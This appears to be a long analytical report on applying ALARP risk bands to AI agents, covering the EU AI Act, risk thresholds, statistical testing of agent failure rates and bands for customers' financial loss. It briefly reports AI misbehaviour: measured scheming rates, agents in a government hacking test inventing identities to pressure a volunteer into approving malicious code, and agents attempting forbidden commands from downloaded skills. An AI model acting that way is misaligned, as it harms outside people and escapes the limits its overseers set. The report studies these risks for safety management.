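Fraser and Bello y Villarino read the European Commission's 2021 draft in nearly the opposite way. That draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971, an international standard for such devices, treated the phrase as similar to ALARP and so let manufacturers consider cost. A later edition of the standard stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, without "room for economic considerations". The current medical-device regulation allows manufacturers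 to stop where a further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI draft did not include that allowance.

The bodies that certify medical devices reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. One set of consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, certifiers took state-of-the-art controls as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the same would happen with AI, and considered "state of the art" too vague to serve as that proof. If it means what leading firms do, the standard changes with competition. They gave the example of Google, which in early 2023 planned to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

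They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which used "as far as technically feasible" and required that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. They recommended ALARP as a possible compromise, or "third way". Risk managers already understand it, and it favours caution without ignoring cost. They also thought its rising disproportion factor suited AI, where the gravest harms may be very unlikely.

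The legislators adopted parts of both texts. They took "as far as technically feasible" from Parliament but dropped "reasonably" before "judged" and Parliament's clause on weighing measures against a system's potential benefits. However, the final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information, and it calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures. A recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind, adds that measures should be proportionate.

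So the case that cost is irrelevant has become weaker, since it is hard to call a ruinously expensive measure appropriate or proportionate. But the case for ALARP is not strong either, because Article 9 never mentions cost or gross disproportion. A court that allowed cost into the test could just as well adopt plain proportionality, with no bias towards safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino pointed out that "as far as technically feasible" would be workable only if courts used the surrounding reasonableness clauses to soften it, and some of those clauses have since been removed.

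Article 9 does resemble HSE's framework in barring a provider from proceeding if the remaining risk is unacceptable, even when the provider has done everything feasible. But HSE publishes indicative figures for the risk of death, and the AI Act gives none for any harm. For many systems, the provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, with the help of technical standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies, which consist mostly of industry insiders, had the expertise or legitimacy to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable.

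### Are prohibited practices an intolerable band?

The AI Act's banned practices resemble HSE's top band in some respects. Article 5, for example, prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not defend such a system by showing that it raises sales. Like HSE's ban on employing under-18s in certain lead work, the rule rests on a view of what society should tolerate rather than on a calculated probability.

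However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the AI Act's categories are not risk thresholds in the strict sense, because they do not depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. A duty holder can move an activity out of HSE's top band by reducing the risk enough, but a call centre cannot make emotion recognition lawful under the Act by making it more accurate. Conversely, HSE's reasoning would put a refund agent with unlimited access to the company's bank account in the top band if nobody trusted the controls, but Article 5 does not prohibit it.

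HSE expects cheap risk reductions even in its lowest band, the broadly acceptable one, whereas Article 9 does not apply to systems outside the high-risk list.

### ALARP or fixed thresholds

Other researchers consider whether AI should be held to ALARP or instead to limits set in advance. Their work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and harms such as terrorist attacks or large-scale cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues explicitly set aside risks to the company itself. The arguments still apply to a company using an agent, because they are about how anyone should decide when a risk is low enough.

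A fixed risk threshold sets how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for such limits. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk will find it harder to justify accepting whatever estimate it gets. Using a common unit, such as expected deaths or money lost, also lets a company spend consistently on different dangers. And because a threshold leaves open how to meet it, a company isn't locked into controls that may soon be out of date.

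Their main objection to thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from. A hard limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Industries disagree on where to set limits, too. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the thresholds in a survey they cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For now, they think developers should mainly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can perform some dangerous task, because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

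*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) relies more on a limit. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then links the tolerance to two measurable signals: one of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and one of how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the level of danger together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

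For example, suppose a company will tolerate £20,000 a year in wrong refunds, and its agent handles £5 million of refunds a year, 2% of which would be paid wrongly without safeguards. That is £100,000 a year, so the safeguards must stop 80% of it. If the error rate doubled, they would have to stop 90%.

With a threshold alone, the company could stop improving at 80%, but ALARP would require it to continue. If better checks cost £10,000 and raised the share to 95%, the company would have to adopt them because they would prevent another £15,000 of losses a year.

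ALARP without a ceiling can also allow too much risk. Suppose that existing checks caught only half of the wrong payments, leaving losses of £50,000 a year, and that catching 80% would cost £400,000 a year. The improvement would save another £30,000 a year, so its cost would be more than 13 times its benefit. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company could refuse the improvement and keep running an agent that loses two and a half times its stated tolerance. A fixed limit would force the company to narrow the agent's job or switch the agent off.

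HSE's framework already combines the two methods by setting a fixed ceiling on risk and applying ALARP below it. Koessler and colleagues say many industries use this arrangement, though they note that critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution. The proposals differ little in principle, but people still disagree about how far to trust the estimates and who should choose the ceiling.

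Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the maximum tolerable risk through a democratic process, as aviation authorities do. Until then, they want developers to state their own limits, because a company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot see it. The same is true of a company that launches a refund agent without writing down what losses it would accept.

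It also matters whether a limit applies to each source of risk or to all of them together. American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a company applied a £20,000 tolerance separately to each of forty agents, it would have accepted a total of £800,000 without anyone deciding to.

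### Harms without an upper limit

Some harms from AI may be too large for ALARP to handle. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They propose ALARP as a solution because it lets the risk owner deploy a system that still carries some risk.

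The arithmetic does not support them if the harm really is infinite, because any safeguard that lowers its probability at all then has infinite benefit. The ratio of cost to benefit is zero, which can never exceed a disproportion factor, so the developer could never refuse a measure. Since not deploying the system is itself a measure, ALARP would forbid deployment.

Putting a finite value on each death makes the calculation possible, but the result depends almost entirely on a guess about probability. At UKOPA's £2.5 million per death, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would count as a loss of £20 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of this by one in a billion would be worth £20 million, or up to £200 million with a factor of 10. If it cut the chance by one in a million, it would be worth up to £200 billion with the same factor. Nobody can tell those two probabilities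 apart for a future AI system. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose value Koessler and colleagues list among the contested moral judgements behind any limit.

HSE's framework has a better answer to such hazards than the ALARP weighing, because it rules out any activity whose controls nobody can trust, without any calculation. It is still difficult to judge when confidence in the controls is justified, and a good safety case would help with that. Feakins and colleagues warn that developers tend to argue for safety only at launch, after testing, when they should have been recording and reducing hazards since the start of development. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. They suggest that a developer may accept the remainder as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer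 would first have to show that no further measure was reasonably practicable.

Most enterprise agents do not raise this problem, because their owners can limit the damage. An agent limited to £100 per refund and 1,000 refunds a day can pay out at most £100,000 a day. The weighing becomes unreliable again when the agent can run code, reach other companies' systems or change its own permissions, because no one can then say how much damage the worst case would do.

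### The case for a legal duty

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for ALARP in high-risk systems, where the case for it is strongest. Such a duty would establish that providers may consider cost but must give safety more weight, which Article 9 leaves unclear. They acknowledged that any test of reasonableness leaves room for disagreement, and that commercial providers will want to settle doubtful cases cheaply. To address this, they proposed resolving uncertainty in favour of caution, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

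Extending the duty to every agent is harder to justify. When a refund agent overpays, the company bears the loss and already has a reason to prevent it. Radov and colleagues argued for legal intervention on nuclear accidents because a company's own loss may be far smaller than society's, and their argument also applies when the agent wrongly refuses refunds. If it wrongly refused £15 to each of 20,000 customers, they would lose £300,000 in total and hardly any would sue. Consumer regulators can punish the company, but usually after the harm, whereas an ALARP duty would make it justify its controls before launch.

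A general duty would also need someone to enforce it. HSE can apply an open-ended test because it has inspectors, published guidance and decades of accepted practice to compare a factory with. Without these, companies would have only the word "gross" to guide them, and the nuclear industry's experience suggests that some would add excessive controls. Others would write whatever justification suited them.

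## How can an agent's risk be measured well enough to place it in a band?

HSE's limits are expressed as the chance that one person dies in a year, whereas tests of AI agents measure failures per task. To place an agent in a band, a company has to convert one into the other and then decide how much to trust the result.

### From failures per task to risk per year

The conversion uses four numbers:

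risk per person per year = (failure rate × tasks per year × harm per failure) ÷ people who share the harm

Safety engineers do the same for industrial accidents. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, multiply deaths per accident by accidents per year and divide by the number of people exposed.

Suppose the gas supplier's agent sorts 200,000 incoming messages a year, 2,000 of them report a leak, and it files 1% of those reports among the billing complaints. That makes 20 misfiled reports a year. If one in a thousand of them leads to a death, the agent causes 0.02 deaths a year, or one every fifty years. Spread over 100,000 customers, the risk is 1 in 5 million per person per year, which is in the broadly acceptable band.

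But customers don't share the risk equally. Suppose half of the leak reports come from 5,000 tenants in homes with old boilers. Each tenant then faces a risk of 1 in 500,000 per year, which is in the tolerable band. HSE's hypothetical person is therefore one of these tenants, and their risk determines the agent's band.

The most exposed group isn't always obvious. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. The technicians are more exposed even though fewer of them die, because there are only eight of them, compared with 30 operators across five shifts. A technician's chance of being among the dead is 50%, and an operator's is 20%. HSE notes that a duty holder may need several hypothetical persons to cover different groups. The gas supplier might add one for customers who write in poor English, if the agent misreads their messages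 more often.

A customer's risk also depends on how often they use the agent. If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid refund claims at random, a customer who makes one valid claim a year has a 2% chance of a wrong refusal that year, while a customer who makes 50 has a 64% chance of at least one.

Testing the agent measures only its failure rate. The number of tasks comes from the company's records, and the harm per failure has to come from past incidents or expert judgement. In the gas example, the least reliable figure is the one-in-a-thousand chance that a misfiled report leads to a death. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the tenants' risk would be 1 in 50,000, and testing the agent would not reveal the mistake.

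### Limits on total risk, applied to single hazards

HSE's limits for individual risk apply to a person's total risk, but engineers often apply them to one hazard at a time. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, see this error in studies that decide how many safeguards a single accident scenario needs. The usual correction is to make the limit ten times stricter for each scenario, assuming that a person faces about ten scenarios of similar risk. Stanley and colleagues admit that this rule is crude.

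An analyst could make almost any job look safe by dividing its hazards finely enough. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), industry guidance for process plants, gives the example of a worker who faces 100 hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance of killing them in a year. Each hazard looks broadly acceptable, but the total risk is 1 in 10,000. If the analyst had grouped the same hazards into ten scenarios of 1 in 100,000, the total would be the same, but none of the scenarios would have looked broadly acceptable.

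The Association advises duty holders to give each scenario or project a justified share of the limit, and to apply the overall limit as well. The overall limit is necessary because the tenfold correction isn't always applied to the lower boundary. For individual risk, Stanley and colleagues propose tightening the upper limit but leaving the broadly acceptable line at 1 in a million for a single scenario. Ten scenarios could each meet that line and still add up to 1 in 100,000.

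The gas supplier could make the same mistake by assessing the risks from misfiled reports, wrong safety advice and late call-outs separately. It should add up these risks to tenants, who also face danger from the pipes and boilers themselves. Under the tenfold rule, the supplier would hold its agent to an upper limit of 1 in 100,000, rather than HSE's 1 in 10,000 for the public.

Stanley and colleagues explain that one person's tolerable risk doesn't depend on how many others share the danger. Some engineers mistakenly tighten the individual limit when more people are exposed. The number of people an accident could kill at once matters for societal risk, which has its own criteria.

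### What a clean test proves

An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tasks, the bound is about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal version of this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

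The 3,000 clean tests therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. For an agent that handles 200,000 tasks a year, that means fewer than about 200 failures. To show a rate below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 clean tests, and the agent could still fail up to about 20 times a year.

A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed to show that an agent's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software on a simulated robot, calculates how many trials are needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The same method at 95% confidence gives these approximate figures for the agent with 200,000 tasks a year.

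| Failure rate to rule out | Failures per year at that rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The tests must also contain the situation that causes the harm. To bring the tenants' risk below 1 in a million, the gas supplier must show that its agent misfiles fewer than 0.5% of leak reports. That takes 600 tests on leak reports, with none misfiled. Only 1% of ordinary messages are leak reports, so a random sample would have to include 60,000 messages.

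Kaur shows that passing every test is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. With 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts, a clean result rules out a failure rate of 1%. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would pass them 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps tell them apart. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. For an agent, that evidence might be a payment cap it has no technical means of exceeding.

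A company can also fool itself by choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, or by fixing the agent and repeating the same tests until it passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

### Why failures cluster

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives two reasons why agents break this assumption. Each step an agent takes depends on what came before, so an early error affects later steps. Safety layers that run on the same model also tend to fail together.

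Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the clustering in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave AI models 507 invented business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, and failed about 64% of attempts on the rest.

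Agents with similar average success rates can differ greatly in how consistently they complete each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 57.4%, but Astra completed 46.9% of tasks correctly every time and Kimi K3 only 17.6%. A company could learn which tasks Astra handles reliably and keep people on the rest. This would be harder with Kimi K3 because its failures are spread over many more tasks.

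Other tests found whole categories of work that agents could not do reliably. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used 33 types of task in ServiceNow, a system for managing workplace requests, with ten variants of each. An agent that worked through ready-made tools got at least one variant of every type wrong, whichever of four models it ran on. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task in the class of decisions labelled "divert".

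When tests are clustered, 3,000 of them can provide no more evidence than a much smaller number of independent tests. Suppose a company writes 30 kinds of refund case and runs each one 100 times without a failure. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given kind, the repeats add no information. The company has only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% of kinds rather than 0.1% of cases.

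### Why test tasks may not resemble real ones

A clean test result is weak evidence about live work unless the test tasks resemble that work. Li and colleagues used simulated customers who cooperate, never misremember a fact and never change their minds. They acknowledge that their tasks do not reproduce the mix of requests at any particular company. The mix matters a great deal because success rates can vary widely by industry. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 68.6% of attempts in retail but only 8.3% in car insurance.

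The wording of instructions can also affect how often an agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and rephrased each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. The effect on success varied widely between models. Technical faults, such as a tool timing out, affected the models less.

The tests can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline customer-service tasks. When Rabanser's team kept only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly, so the faulty tasks had made the agents look worse than they were.

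A test can also understate an agent's risk. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) studied "skills", which are downloadable instructions that teach an agent a task. Registry scanners had rated the selected skills clean, but each skill's instructions included an action many companies forbid, such as downloading and running code from the internet. The agent attempted a forbidden action in 4 of 54 runs in an early experiment and in 23 of 53 runs in a later one. The most likely explanation is that the later agent could execute commands, while the earlier one used up its turns checking whether its tools worked. The later experiment also selected its skills differently, so the ability to execute commands may not explain the whole increase.

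### Measured rates, before and after safeguards

A company needs to know each agent's failure rate with and without safeguards. The rate with safeguards determines the band, because the bands apply to residual risk. The difference between the rates with and without a particular safeguard shows how much harm it prevents, which is the benefit side of the gross-disproportion test.

Li and colleagues' figures measure risk before mitigation, because they describe no human reviewer or second model that screens the agent's actions. The figures also measure failure to finish the task, which is often harmless. For Claude Opus 5, 96.4% of failures were mainly tool errors, such as a failed lookup from which the agent never recovered. Only 2.0% were mainly wrong changes to the records, such as a change to the wrong customer's order. These were about 0.7% of all attempts, or roughly 1,300 wrong changes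 a year for an agent that attempts 200,000 tasks a year. GPT-5.4 completed almost as many tasks, but 8.3% of its failures were mainly wrong changes, or about 5,800 a year for the same number of attempts. These are probably underestimates, because Li and colleagues assigned each failure to a single category and some agents with tool errors carried on as if their actions had succeeded.

Rabanser and colleagues looked at harmful errors more directly. They ran each task five times and had a language model check the transcripts for broken rules. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Newer models broke fewer rules, but overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. They reported safety separately from the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

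METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses another measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with 50% success, or 80% in a stricter version. The time horizon is useful for comparing models, but even at 80% success, an agent handling 200,000 tasks a year would fail 40,000 of them.

The most serious failures occurred in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten of them, the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project.

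AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies they occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, so these rates also describe risk before mitigation. They don't transfer to an office agent, whose task isn't hacking.

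The AISI runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some task prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs show that it is possible, and a company whose agent can reach the open internet should include it as a hazard.

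*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* measured the same agent before and after adding a software gate that checked each command before it ran. The gate stopped the forbidden actions in all 23 runs where the agent attempted one, so the share of runs in which a forbidden action got through fell from 43% to zero. But 23 successes out of 23 are also consistent with a gate that misses up to about 15% of attempts, which would let forbidden actions through in up to about 6% of runs. Both rates would probably be lower for skills without forbidden instructions.

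A company can collect both rates from one test if it logs every prohibited action the agent attempts and whether the safeguards block it, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* advises. Approval records alone are poor evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that ten clean approvals in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 25.9%.

### The human baseline

HSE assesses the benefit of a safety measure against the present situation. For most agents, that means people doing the work, so the natural question is whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do. Benchmarks seldom include this comparison. Li and colleagues' leaderboard, for example, ranks models against each other but not against human staff.

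A company would normally have to run its own comparison, giving the agent and the staff the same cases and checking their results in the same way. The comparison should include the safeguards on both sides, since clerks often work with supervisors and payment limits. It would also need to be large. If clerks make harmful errors in 0.5% of cases and the agent in 0.3%, each would have to handle roughly 16,000 cases for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

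Even with good data, showing that an agent is no worse than the person it replaces doesn't show that its risk is ALARP. Suppose clerks handle 200,000 tasks a year and make 1,000 harmful errors that cost customers £50 each, or £50,000 in total. An agent that made 600 such errors on the same tasks would cause £30,000 of harm and pass the comparison. But if an automatic check costing £20,000 a year would halve the agent's errors, it would prevent £15,000 of harm. The check would cost about 1.3 times the harm it prevents, so with a disproportion factor of 3, ALARP would require it.

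ALARP can also be more lenient than the comparison. An agent that made 1,400 errors, causing £70,000 of harm, but saved £400,000 a year in wages would fail the comparison. Under ALARP, keeping the clerks is a safety measure that costs £400,000 and prevents £20,000 of harm, a ratio of 20. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company could replace them, provided that the risk was not intolerable and it had adopted every other reasonably practicable safeguard. HSE's rule against accepting a less protective option because it is cheaper wouldn't prevent this, since the rule applies only when the more protective option passes the cost test.

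Comparing the agent with people would matter again if regulators came to treat human handling of a task as relevant good practice. The company would then have to show that its agent was at least as effective before departing from that practice.

An agent and a clerk with the same error rate can also pose different risks. A clerk who misunderstands a refund rule gets their own cases wrong until a colleague notices, while an agent with the same misunderstanding could apply it to every customer on the same day. HSE gives extra weight to accidents with many victims, and by the same reasoning a company should require more of an agent than matching the clerks' average error rate.

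## Can bands built on deaths be redrawn for financial loss?

HSE had three advantages when it put numbers on its bands. Death is one kind of harm, equally final for everyone, so HSE could count deaths. It could also compare a new risk with the known risks of death that people already live with. And the public had a say, through the planning inquiries and the comments HSE received.

Money is only partly a common measure of harm. A company can count lost pounds exactly, but losing £500 is a nuisance to one customer and makes another miss a rent payment. The company can still compare an agent's mistakes with those its clerks already make. Public deliberation is the weakest basis for financial bands, because regulators have consulted on how much harm customers should bear but have not settled on a figure.

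### The environmental precedent

British industry faced a harder version of this problem with environmental damage, because a poisoned river and a burnt nature reserve have no common unit. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) require operators of oil terminals, chemical works and similar sites to control the risk of major accidents to the environment as well as to people. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies, trade unions and regulators work together, extended the bands to environmental harm. Its *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* is voluntary, but *ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) calls it the de facto approach and applies it to EDF Energy's nuclear power stations.

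The method starts with a threshold, below which damage doesn't count as a major accident. For a nature site of national importance, the threshold is roughly 10% of the site or half a hectare. For drinking water, it is 1,000 person-hours without supply. The damage must also last, so land that would recover within three years falls outside the scheme, however large the area.

Above the threshold, the assessor gives the accident one score for severity and extent combined, and another for the time nature would need to recover without help. A grid turns the two scores into a level from A to D. Each level's frequency limits are ten times stricter than those of the level before. The table applies this to a protected nature site on land.

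| Level | Example of damage | Intolerable above, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–50% of the site, recovering in 3–20 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 10–50% of the site, recovering in 20–50 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 10–50% of the site, recovering in over 50 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| D | Over 50% of the site, recovering in over 50 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

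The limits apply to the combined risk from all accidents at an industrial site that could do that much damage, or worse, to the same river or reserve. An operator with twenty tanks beside a river must add up the risk from all of them.

Without a public inquiry to draw on, CDOIF took its frequency limits from government reports of 1998 and 1999 and checked them against ten years of British accident data. Its working group settled the recovery times by discussion and expert judgement. The accident data can't have tested the strictest limits, because even a thousand sites would produce only 10,000 site-years of records in a decade, far too few to estimate the frequency of an accident expected once in 100,000 years.

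So bands can be drawn without a single unit for measuring harm, if experts can agree on a ranking. Weighing costs against benefits was harder. Davy and colleagues reported that no regulator-backed guidance explained how to price environmental damage, whereas ALARP work on human safety generally relies on one accepted figure per death. At one station they judged a £50,000 alarm for oil in the drains worthwhile because they valued its benefit at £124,000, but that figure depended on a price for pollution that no regulator had endorsed. Financial loss is easier to price because it is already in pounds.

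### The company's loss and the customer's loss

When the refund agent wrongly pays a claim, the company loses money. When it wrongly refuses one, the customer does.

A company can decide how much of its own money to risk. Its board can set a risk appetite, the amount of loss it is willing to bear in pursuit of its aims. It can also hold capital to absorb the losses of a bad year and insure against larger ones. HSE would count avoided overpayments as a saving, which the disproportion factor does not multiply. CDOIF similarly excludes lost production, damaged assets and insurance premiums from the benefits, but notes that operators may consider them when deciding whether to invest.

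A customer's financial loss is harm to someone other than the company, but the 1974 Act doesn't cover it. A company that extends ALARP to money therefore has to add avoided customer losses to the benefit side on its own initiative, and the disproportion factor then applies to them.

Suppose two checks each cost £50,000 a year and prevent £20,000 of losses, so each costs 2.5 times its benefit. The first prevents overpayments, and the company may decline it as a bad investment. The second prevents wrong refusals, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the company must adopt it.

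A company's loss can also become its customers' loss. If the agent overpays a customer by £800 and the company reclaims the money a year later, after the customer has spent it, the company's error leaves the customer in debt. A large enough loss could also bankrupt the company and leave its customers unpaid. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, tells firms to consider their own financial loss where it could harm consumers, according to *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

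### Limits that finance already uses

Banks set an operational-risk appetite, which limits the losses they will accept from failed processes, people and systems. This limit suits losses from overpayments, because a bank can judge how much its own earnings and capital can absorb. It is a poor guide to customers' losses, because a bank with £1 billion of capital could easily absorb a sum that would ruin a thousand households.

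British financial regulators have come closer to setting an intolerable band for customers. Since March 2022, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, have required firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. This is the longest disruption the firm could allow, measured in time and any other useful metric. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) places the limit at the point where disruption would first cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk. Under the FCA's *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021*, a service is important if its disruption could cause intolerable harm to "any one or more" clients, so a firm cannot dismiss harm to one client by averaging it across all of them.

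The FCA declined to define intolerable harm because it varies between firms and sectors. It lists factors to consider, such as the number of consumers affected, how vulnerable they are and how much they lose. As a general guide, harm is intolerable if consumers cannot easily recover from it, for example when the firm cannot restore a client's correct financial position. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), written for insurers, divides this into levels. Customers have suffered inconvenience if the firm has already fixed their problem, and harm if they are left worse off in a way the firm can still remedy. More serious effects, such as a threat to the firm's own soundness, rank above harm.

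Firms therefore set their own impact tolerances by judgement, and the regulators supervise the results. A company could borrow the FCA's notion of harm that people cannot easily recover from, but impact tolerances cannot replace the bands because they limit how long a disruption may last, not how often it may happen. They also concern services that stop working, whereas an agent can wrongly refuse claims all year without going out of service.

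The third precedent, *ALARP Criteria to Estimate Acceptability and Tolerability Thresholds of the Investment Risk* (Maselli, Macchiaroli and Nesticò, 2021), does give numerical thresholds. It applies the bands to civil engineering projects in Europe. A project is unacceptable to an investor if its expected return is below 5.6% a year, broadly acceptable above 7.8%, and tolerable in between if its risk is ALARP.

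They derived both thresholds from financial markets using the capital asset pricing model:

expected return = risk-free return + β × (market return − risk-free return)

β measures how strongly an investment's return moves with the market. The lower threshold uses the average β of listed European construction firms, and the upper one uses the average β of the riskiest quarter of those firms. Both thresholds also allow for the cost of the firms' debt.

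The thresholds depend on where the project is. In *Una stima per l'accettabilità del rischio d'investimento* (2021), Maselli and Macchiaroli found a tolerable range of 8.8% to 11.2% for the expected return on a project in Campania, in southern Italy. A project expected to return 8% would be broadly acceptable by the European thresholds but unacceptable by the Campanian ones. This difference is reasonable for investors, who can demand a higher return where the risk is higher.

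Market prices show what people require in order to take a risk voluntarily, but nobody pays a refund agent's customers to bear the chance of a wrong refusal. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) cites Maselli and colleagues when it compares the Act's high-risk tier to the ALARP band. Their work may support the general idea of a middle band, but its thresholds don't apply to people who have risk imposed on them.

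### Illustrative bands for a customer's loss

A company could instead follow CDOIF and rank losses by how hard they are to recover from. The bands below are based on the size of the loss relative to the customer's monthly income after tax, and on whether savings would cover it. No regulator has endorsed these bands.

| Level | Loss to one customer | Intolerable above, per customer per year | Broadly acceptable below |
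|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 1–5% of a month's income | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate | 5–25%, covered by savings | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious | Over 25%, or over 5% if savings do not cover it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ruinous | Insolvency, loss of a home, or a loss that would take many years to make good | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The limits for ruin are HSE's limits for the death of a member of the public, and the limits get ten times looser with each step down in severity. Ruin is not as bad as death, which is a reason for looser limits. But HSE's ceiling is for risks imposed in the wider interest of society, and a company that wants to save on clerks has a weaker claim to serve that interest than a power station does, which is a reason for tighter limits. The two reasons don't necessarily cancel out, so a company could defend limits several times higher or lower.

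As in CDOIF's scheme, each limit covers losses at that level or worse, from all the company's agents together. No limit applies to losses under 1% of a month's income, though the company should still take cheap steps to prevent them.

A company might instead use a flat limit, letting its agent decide any claim up to £500 alone because it regards a £500 mistake as minor. One customer takes home £1,250 a month and has £300 in savings, while another takes home £12,500 and has plenty saved. A wrongly refused £500 claim costs the first customer 40% of a month's take-home pay, a serious loss, and the second 4%, a slight one. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of such a refusal in a year, the risk is intolerable for the first customer and tolerable for the second, but the flat limit treats them the same.

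The company seldom knows what its customers earn, and collecting the information would create a privacy risk. It can instead assess a hypothetical person, as HSE does, here a customer with a low income and little saved. The limit set for that customer would usually apply to everyone. It would depend on whom the company serves, so a seller of prepaid electricity would need a lower limit than a seller of yachts.

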